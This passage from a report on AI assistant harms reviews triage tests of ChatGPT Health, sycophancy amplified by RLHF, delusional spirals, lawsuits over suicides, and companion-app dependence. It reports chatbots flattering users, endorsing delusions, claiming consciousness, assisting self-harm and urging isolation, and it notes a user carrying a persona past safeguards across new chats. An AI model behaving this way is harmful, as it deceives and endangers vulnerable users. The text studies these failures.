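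Cotte and colleagues studied what patients intended to do and what care they actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, the tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers usually take users through a series of questions, so they don't have to know which details matter.

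An ordinary chatbot can help in the same way. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes a Reddit post about a man who dropped his chopsticks at dinner, spoke strangely and then seemed to recover. His family nearly let him sleep it off, which would have delayed treatment, but ChatGPT urged them to get emergency help, and the hospital confirmed a stroke. This is one unverified story, but the advice matched official guidance.

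### Tests of emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls this the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

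*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with symptoms only and one with added findings such as blood tests. It tested each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care and whether relatives played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for recommendations ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had set the correct answers.

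It was right 93.0% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but only 48.4% of the time for emergencies. In the other 33 of 64 emergency answers, it recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home, though it told none of them to go to an emergency department.

The 52% figure for missed emergencies is based on two versions each of two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed only five of the 32 ketoacidosis cases, or 16%, and it missed no emergencies in 128 answers in an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The 52% therefore mainly reflects its answers about one asthma patient, whom the researchers described in 32 ways.

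When relatives played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. A banner offering crisis support also appeared inconsistently, as discussed in the next section.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the answer format produced much of the problem. The prompt had ruled out clarifying questions and required a single-letter answer, which patients don't ask for. The team gave the same 60 cases to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models rated 17% of the emergencies too low. A language model then rewrote the cases in a patient's everyday language, and a doctor checked the results. On these versions,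 the six models rated 50% of the emergencies too low when they answered freely and 21% when they had to answer with a letter.

The free-text answers were often better than their scores suggested. A typical one told the diabetic patient to check her glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't measure them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and had to convert this advice into a letter for how soon the patient should get care. They usually chose the letter for 24 to 48 hours. The team's own doctor considered 20 of 23 sampled answers safe and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The Mount Sinai doctors had read that patient's rising carbon dioxide as a sign of impending respiratory failure, so some of the measured error is a disagreement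 between doctors.

This criticism gives reason to doubt the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. They also collected new answers in each format, so the advice itself may have differed between formats. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergency cases in their original wording, without the 16 variations.

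OpenAI welcomed independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. Healthcare Brew (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but that disclaimer doesn't cover triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's launch material, which lists advising people on how urgently to see a clinician among the product's purposes.

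*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which three assistants answered 150 questions about breathing problems through their ordinary websites, without being forced to answer with a letter. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. They judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's first answers clinically acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0% of Grok 4.1's. Major safety errors occurred in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of answers, respectively.

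| Test | System | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | One letter | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, original prompt | One letter | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, everyday language | Free text | 50% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, everyday language | One letter | 21% |
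| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Free text | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Free text | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Free text | 22% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they cover different emergencies and use different scales. Xiao and colleagues used 50 emergency questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% means four bad answers. They included equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions. Real users don't ask questions in those proportions, so multiplying the 3.3% by OpenAI's 300 million users wouldn't give the number of dangerous answers. They also asked every question a second time in a new conversation. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%, so two users who ask the same question may not get equally good advice.

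### What better models change

False advice should become less common as models improve. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023), doctors judged ChatGPT 3.5's triage unsafe in 15 of 37 emergency-department cases and ChatGPT 4.0's in eight. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and OpenAI's o3 60%. But HealthBench's conversations are already written and the model supplies only the next reply, so a higher score doesn't show that a worried person would mention the right symptom or follow the advice.

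More capable models don't necessarily ask more questions. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question 52% of the time and Claude Opus 17%. They propose testing models in longer conversations with scripted replies, so that a model can ask for a glucose reading and receive one. Until developers publish such tests, an experiment with people is better evidence about a model upgrade than a benchmark score.

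Connecting an assistant to medical records or a fitness tracker could supply facts that users forget. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, adding objective findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. For a sore throat, a negative test result stopped ChatGPT Health from recommending unnecessary visits. The findings didn't help with emergencies. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 56.2% of them with the findings and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. With the asthma patient, it identified the raised carbon dioxide as a warning sign and then explained it away. More data may spare users many needless appointments without preventing the missed emergencies that do the most damage.

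A model that knows more about nutrition can also write a more effective starvation diet, so medical knowledge does not protect users whose aim is harmful. For these requests, developers need to measure whether a model still refuses after the user rephrases the question several times.

The man with bromide poisoning had to find a seller himself. An agent with payment tools could have ordered the chemical in the same conversation, though it might also have read on the product page that the chemical wasn't food.

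## Reinforcement of false beliefs and suicidal thinking

People also tell assistants what they believe about their own lives. A man may write that his neighbours are spying on him, or a teenager may write that her family would be better off without her. The assistant can strengthen such a belief by agreeing with it. Most of these cases belong under "affirmed a belief" in the working scheme, though in some of the worst the assistant allegedly introduced the belief.

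Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person firmly holds despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a wider condition that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking, so the popular name "AI psychosis" is too strong for many of the reported cases. A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which the user and the assistant both keep strengthening a false belief.

### How training rewards agreement

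Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It comes largely from training on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

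Raters like both correct answers and replies that agree with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. The ratings don't record why a rater chose a reply, so the reward model learns to score agreement itself more highly.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Under the standard formula, the odds of an agreeing reply then change like this:

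new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the agreeing reply's score minus the disagreeing reply's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose raters pick the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies. A typical reward model then scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow about 7.4-fold, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. A bias too small to notice in a handful of comparisons could therefore make a model agree much more often.

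*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification and proposes a change to training that keeps agreement from rising. *Via Negativa* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies can't capture everything the rater values. That may be true if developers only collect more comparisons of the same kind, but they can also change what they reward.

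### How a conversation escalates

Suppose a man notices the same van outside his house twice and asks an assistant whether that is strange. It replies that he has good instincts. The next evening he writes that somebody is watching him and that the assistant had found the van suspicious too. It agrees again and suggests keeping a record of unusual vehicles. He soon has a long list, because anyone who looks for unusual vehicles will find some.

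By the end of the week, the model is working from a text that contains the man's suspicion, its own agreement and pages of supposed signs. It produces a likely continuation of that text, and after 200 messages of agreement, more agreement is likely. The man treats the replies as a second opinion, although they depend largely on what he wrote.

A long exchange of this kind can also resemble fiction. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning text that a version of the model Qwen3.5 generated before its replies. This text often described the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play, and justified harmful replies on that basis. A user who believes the replies does not know that the model is treating the conversation as fiction.

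### A rational user can be misled too

It would be easy to assume that only gullible people get caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that assumption with a mathematical model. An imaginary user doesn't know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and gives each a probability of 50%. In the model's world they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

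1. The user states one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each is worrying with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
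4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose she says that vaccines may be dangerous and receives a worrying report. Her new probability that they are dangerous is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

After a second worrying report, her probability of danger is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Each worrying report multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1 and she is more than 99% sure. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral because someone that confident might cancel a vaccination.

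At 69%, she states the false opinion about seven times in ten, so a sycophantic chatbot supports it more often than before. Her arithmetic is correct, but she counts each report as independent evidence when many only reflect what she has just said.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood. Even when it was sycophantic only 10% of the time, significantly more users were convinced than with an impartial chatbot. The researchers cite a rough estimate that real models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false statements alone.

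Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem. If vaccines are safe, a randomly chosen fact is worrying 40% of the time, but at least one of two is worrying 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A truthful chatbot can therefore give a worried user a true, worrying fact in 64% of rounds, and she will assume it was chosen at random.

Warning the user helps more. Another version of the user, who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much from its replies, was misled far less often. She was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but above that she could easily detect the flattery. Because her picture of the chatbot is accurate, probability theory implies that she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Real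 people may do worse. Eugene Torres, an accountant, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the user starts out 50% sure. Someone who gave an idea one chance in a million would need 46 more supporting reports than opposing ones, and she would almost never voice it, so a sycophantic chatbot would keep supporting the truth. The model is therefore a better account of how a suspicion grows than of how someone first comes to hold an outlandish belief. It also leaves out friends, newspapers and search engines that the user could check against, so it is most relevant to people who talk to little besides a chatbot.

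### What families and states allege

The most detailed cases come from the press and the courts, but they are also the weakest evidence of cause. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by late 2025. They also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These totals can't show how common such spirals are.

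Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their 16-year-old son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since an assistant can recommend a helpline in one reply and help with a plan in the next.

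The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The court combined twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Lanier Law Firm, one of the plaintiffs' firms, later counted 19 in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the court agrees, product liability law may not apply, and the families could lose those claims without a ruling on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December.

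Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to the complaint on behalf of his estate, ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain and that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and it allegedly convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Her estate has a separate case in the San Francisco proceeding. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss his estate's case because the two overlap, but the judge let both continue on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. An incident record should also separate the two deaths, because only the son's is a harm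 to a user.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel planning, and died by suicide that October. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* describes the March 2026 complaint, in which his family's lawyers say Gemini presented itself as his conscious "AI wife", sent him on missions and finally encouraged his suicide. On one mission, he allegedly took knives and drove over 90 minutes to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck that never came. When he asked whether this was role play, Gemini treated the question as a sign of dissociation, according to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*.

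Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Neither account has been tested at trial. If Gemini did introduce the missions, the case belongs under "advised", with the assistant as instigator.

More cases followed in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI was sued by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died by suicide in April. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies until January, when he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents say ChatGPT led him towards nihilism over the next three months and didn't alert anyone when, 23 days before his death, he asked about ending his life. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT began the philosophical conversations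 unprompted. He was already reading Marcus Aurelius, so the full logs will matter because they can show whether he or ChatGPT first connected philosophy with death.

In October, two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis. In November, a case against Google reached a federal court in California. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Gemini on a school laptop coached their 13-year-old daughter on her suicide plan.

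Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state could probably win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory might add little to what is known about causation.

### What the chat logs show

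Complete logs are better evidence of how a spiral develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to label the whole collection. In a sample of 560 messages that people also labeled, the model's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

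In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% the chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious. The paper reports sycophancy in over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures include summaries of what the user had said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and may often be harmless.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was conscious. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to write them. A later section covers attachment.

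The researchers checked by hand every message labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, which is a reason for caution about unchecked labels. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time, or in about seven of the 69 cases. After violent messages, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

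Many of the 19 users came from a support group or cases journalists had covered, and all had come to harm. Without logs from heavy users who stayed well, it is unclear whether such replies are unusual.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, found that 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of users' messages. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This supports the idea of a feedback loop between user and chatbot. But the study wasn't an experiment, so an illness that worsened for other reasons could also have made the user's messages follow the chatbot's more closely.

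### Experiments on agreement

Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to read or receive either sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI advice about conflicts with others. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

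People who received the agreeable advice were less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the AI more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Because participants received one version or the other at random, the difference in advice very probably changed their judgement.

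The participants were ordinary people with everyday quarrels, so the effect isn't limited to those with a mental illness. But the experiments measured what people said shortly afterwards, and refusing to apologise to a flatmate is very different from believing in a conspiracy. The higher ratings also show why developers find sycophancy hard to remove, since a company that trains on user approval rewards the replies that made people less fair to others.

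Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in people, so some test models on simulated users instead. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench has another model, Kimi-K2, play a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points for safety and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Such a test can compare how readily models go along with strange ideas, but it doesn't measure the effects on real users. Its 20-turn conversations are also short compared with those in the lawsuits.

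### Does the assistant start the delusion?

An assistant might start a delusion in someone who was well, speed up one already developing, or attract people who were falling ill anyway. The expected timing differs among these cases.

| Possibility | What it predicts | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts the delusion | No symptoms before heavy use, and the false idea appears first in a reply | Medical history together with complete logs |
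| It speeds the delusion up | Early symptoms come first, then worsen faster with a more agreeable model | A comparison of similar people who used different models |
| It attracts people falling ill | Use rises after the first symptoms, and the illness would have run the same course | Dated symptoms from relatives or doctors, set against usage records |

The fact that a user had no history of mental illness doesn't prove that the assistant caused their illness, though families often cite it as evidence. Torres had no such history, and Habib's parents say the police found none in their son. But relatives can miss early symptoms, and every psychotic illness has a first episode. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so some will fall ill for the first time during a period of heavy use, whatever the assistant writes to them.

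Other plaintiffs were clearly vulnerable beforehand. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. The lawyers for Soelberg's estate write that he was "more than ready to believe" in the world ChatGPT described. The claim that ChatGPT made an existing problem worse is easier to believe than the claim that it created one. But mania itself can make someone stay up all night writing messages, so heavy use may be a symptom.

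Clinical records can help establish when a patient's illness began. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes, in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and a case report by Pierre and colleagues on one patient with new-onset psychosis. Neither study shows how the patients would have fared without the chatbot.

Of the three possibilities, the evidence best supports the idea that assistants speed up delusions. In the logs, the chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions, and in the experiments, agreement changed people's judgement. It is plausible but unproven that assistants start delusions, and they probably also attract some people who are already unwell. A developer could learn much more by releasing a less agreeable model to randomly chosen users first and comparing how often signs of crisis appear among them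 and among other users.

Classifying a case often doesn't require knowing where the delusion began. If a less sycophantic assistant would have left the user with a milder or shorter illness, the case meets the better-design test of harm, even if the user was ill from the start. The record should still note any earlier illness, because it affects estimates of how many other users face the same risk.

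### What newer models changed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Withdrawing the update only restored the previous version, and GPT-4o remained in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

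In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive mental-health conversations. OpenAI set those standards and measured the results itself, so an independent test is more informative.

*DelusionEval* provides one, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. The researchers gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to judge that reply. The delusional category in the table covers replies in which the model endorses a delusion, claims consciousness, claims abilities it lacks or talks of mystical awakening.

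| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Help with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | about 70% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

The fairer comparison for GPT-5.4 is with the retested GPT-4o, not the original replies, and it shows a reduction of 69%. The researchers selected the conversations because the original replies were harmful, so almost any fresh set of replies would look better. GPT-4o itself improved from 86.2% to 50.3% when it answered again, though the original product's hidden instructions or memory may account for part of that difference. The 69% reduction is in the range OpenAI reported for its earlier update, although the model and the measure were different.

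Newer models are not always better. GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content 32.3% of the time, less often than its successor, GPT-4o. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 expressed romantic or personal attachment more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%). More reasoning before each reply made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Judging an upgrade therefore requires results for that particular model, and the newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

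OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, and an OpenAI model was the judge, which could have favoured other OpenAI models. The new models also had to continue conversations that older chatbots had already handled badly. They might never have let a conversation reach that point, so the test could make them look worse than they are in use. On the other hand, leaving out memory could make them look better, because a stored profile of the user can increase sycophancy, as a later section explains.

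The Habib case suggests that the problem did not end with GPT-4o. When he asked on 30 March 2026 about ending his life, OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from the app, so he was almost certainly using a newer model.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. *DelusionEval* measured this effect by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

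Some of that could be imitation, because a longer history contains more bad replies to copy. But even after the researchers adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared, an extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about four. Length itself seems to matter, though the study doesn't establish why. Developers may train mostly on short conversations, or a model may give less weight to a rule from the start of a conversation when thousands of lines of text follow it.

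Safeguards that check one message at a time can also miss warning signs that depend on earlier messages. They can't tell whether "I've decided, and I feel calm about it" comes from someone who has written about death for a week or from someone choosing a university. Even an explicit statement doesn't always trigger the right response. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, the crisis-support banner appeared less often when a suicidal patient named a method than when he didn't, although a specific method usually signals greater danger.

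Starting a new conversation should help, since it removes the accumulated text. But one participant in the chat-log study asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. An assistant with memory can carry such material forward without the user pasting anything.

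## Emotional dependence and surrendered judgement

An assistant can harm a user without telling her anything false. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and talks to her assistant every evening. Six months later she has stopped answering her old friends' messages. When her boyfriend upsets her, she asks the assistant what to do and sends him whatever it writes. No single reply accounts for her losing touch with her friends or relying on the assistant's judgement over her own, so her case falls under "became relied upon" in the working scheme.

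Emotional dependence is an attachment to an assistant that displaces other relationships or that the user finds hard to break. Surrendered judgement is letting the assistant decide personal matters. Either can occur without the other. A user may be very attached to a chatbot but ignore its advice, or feel no attachment but consult it before answering any text.

### When reliance is useful

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI system for emotional support and regulation. It becomes overreliance only when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Hours of use therefore don't show whether someone is overreliant. A housebound man who chats for two hours a day and still phones his sister may be better off for it, while someone who chats for 20 minutes a day may be doing so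 compulsively, having tried five times to stop.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for judgement. A driver who relies on GPS may never learn to navigate by the stars, but she still goes where she wants, and following a doctor's advice is usually sensible. The paper considers reliance harmful when it leaves someone with false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their own values.

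| Pattern | Signs in the conversations | What to find out from the user's life |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reliance | She brings particular problems, disagrees with some replies and mentions other people's advice | Whether she manages normally when the assistant is unavailable |
| Emotional dependence | She writes that nobody else understands her, feels guilty for being away, or returns after trying to quit | Whether she has given up friends, sleep or work for it |
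| Surrendered judgement | She asks what to do at every step, accepts the answer at once and sends its wording unchanged | Whether she can give her own reasons, and whether she regrets the result |

None of these signs is enough alone, since people also tell a new partner that nobody else understands them.

Dependence also gives the developer power over the user. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), a paper on appropriate relationships with assistants, lists among the risks exploiting users' emotional dependence and letting them depend on a product without adequate commitment to their needs. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of people who used the companion app Soulmate. When it shut down, users who may have been content with it until then described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

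### What companion conversations contain

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role play. They coded 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance separately from 35 kinds of harm, so a strong attachment didn't count as harm by definition. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 10.5% contained a harm that the coders could link to the user's relationship with the AI.

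The most common behaviours counted in the 63.2% were treating the AI as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, which is what companion apps are for, so the figure is not a rate of dependence. Users suggested that they had less need of other people in only five conversations, and described failing to stop in only one. The messages coded for overreliance were also concentrated in a few people, with five conversations containing 61% of them.

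The harms varied a lot. A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name, which left him feeling ignored and heartbroken. Another user felt guilty for not spending enough time with a chatbot she treated as her partner. A third had relied on a chatbot's advice about her boyfriend and told it that she would hold it responsible if they broke up. The man's distress came from one bad reply, but the other two cases came from trust built over more than one exchange, possibly over weeks or months.

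Transcripts are a poor place to look for the most serious signs, because compulsive use and displacement appear mostly outside the chat, in repeated attempts to quit or cancelled dinners. Transcripts can also be short. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered only about two and a half hours. The researchers also tested three open models as automatic detectors. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but every set-up missed all the examples of compulsive return and of needing other people less. There were only six such examples, so better detectors may be possible, but a developer using these would miss the behaviours closest to the definition of emotional dependence.

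### Companion roles and signs of addiction

People's own accounts can cover what happens outside the chat. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to find 8,207 interactions described in the posts and to assign each companion one of ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner or coach. They also used it to look for six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, growing attachment, anxiety after stopping, disruption of daily life and failed attempts to quit.

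Using the companion to change one's mood was the most common sign overall and appeared in 38% of interactions with romantic partners. Preoccupation appeared in 32% of interactions with "soulmates" and 29% of those with romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more often associated with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which is surprising because these roles sound more practical. This may mean that an assistant can disrupt someone's life without romance, but people whose lives are already in disorder may also be more likely to want a coach.

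The threshold for a sign of addiction was low. One user blushed and was distracted at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito. The researchers count this as both preoccupation and mood change, though few people would see it as addiction if the boyfriend were human.

People chose whether to post, so the 25% for coaches is not the share of all coach users whose coach disrupted their lives. For the large Character.AI community, the researchers also kept only posts above a popularity threshold, which probably favours dramatic stories. Even the comparison between roles could mislead if people with a romantic companion are less willing to post about its drawbacks.

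### Replies that encourage isolation

Simulated users avoid this selection problem, because the researchers decide who takes part and what they bring up. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine characters, including people with depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The characters used paid Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and went through 25 risky scenarios. Across 1,674 exchanges, a second model judged about 15% of Replika's replies harmful.

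When a depressed character was withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of Replika's replies were classified as harmful. One reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Most of Replika's replies were kind, and the kindness was often what made them harmful. About 91% supported or mirrored what the character had written, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. Support is welcome after a bad day at work, but it does harm when a user plans to stop seeing her friends. The same method classified 35.7% of Character.AI's replies as harmful.

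As with other tests built to provoke bad replies, these percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The 46.9% is probably 15 replies out of 32, judging by the size of the data set. Because the user is simulated, the test shows what Replika may write to an isolated person, but not whether that person would believe it or close the app in irritation. It also can't show whether someone would lose friends or become lonelier.

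### Letting the assistant decide

Surrendered judgement is easier to study in conversations, because users often ask outright for a decision. Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with nothing relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion:

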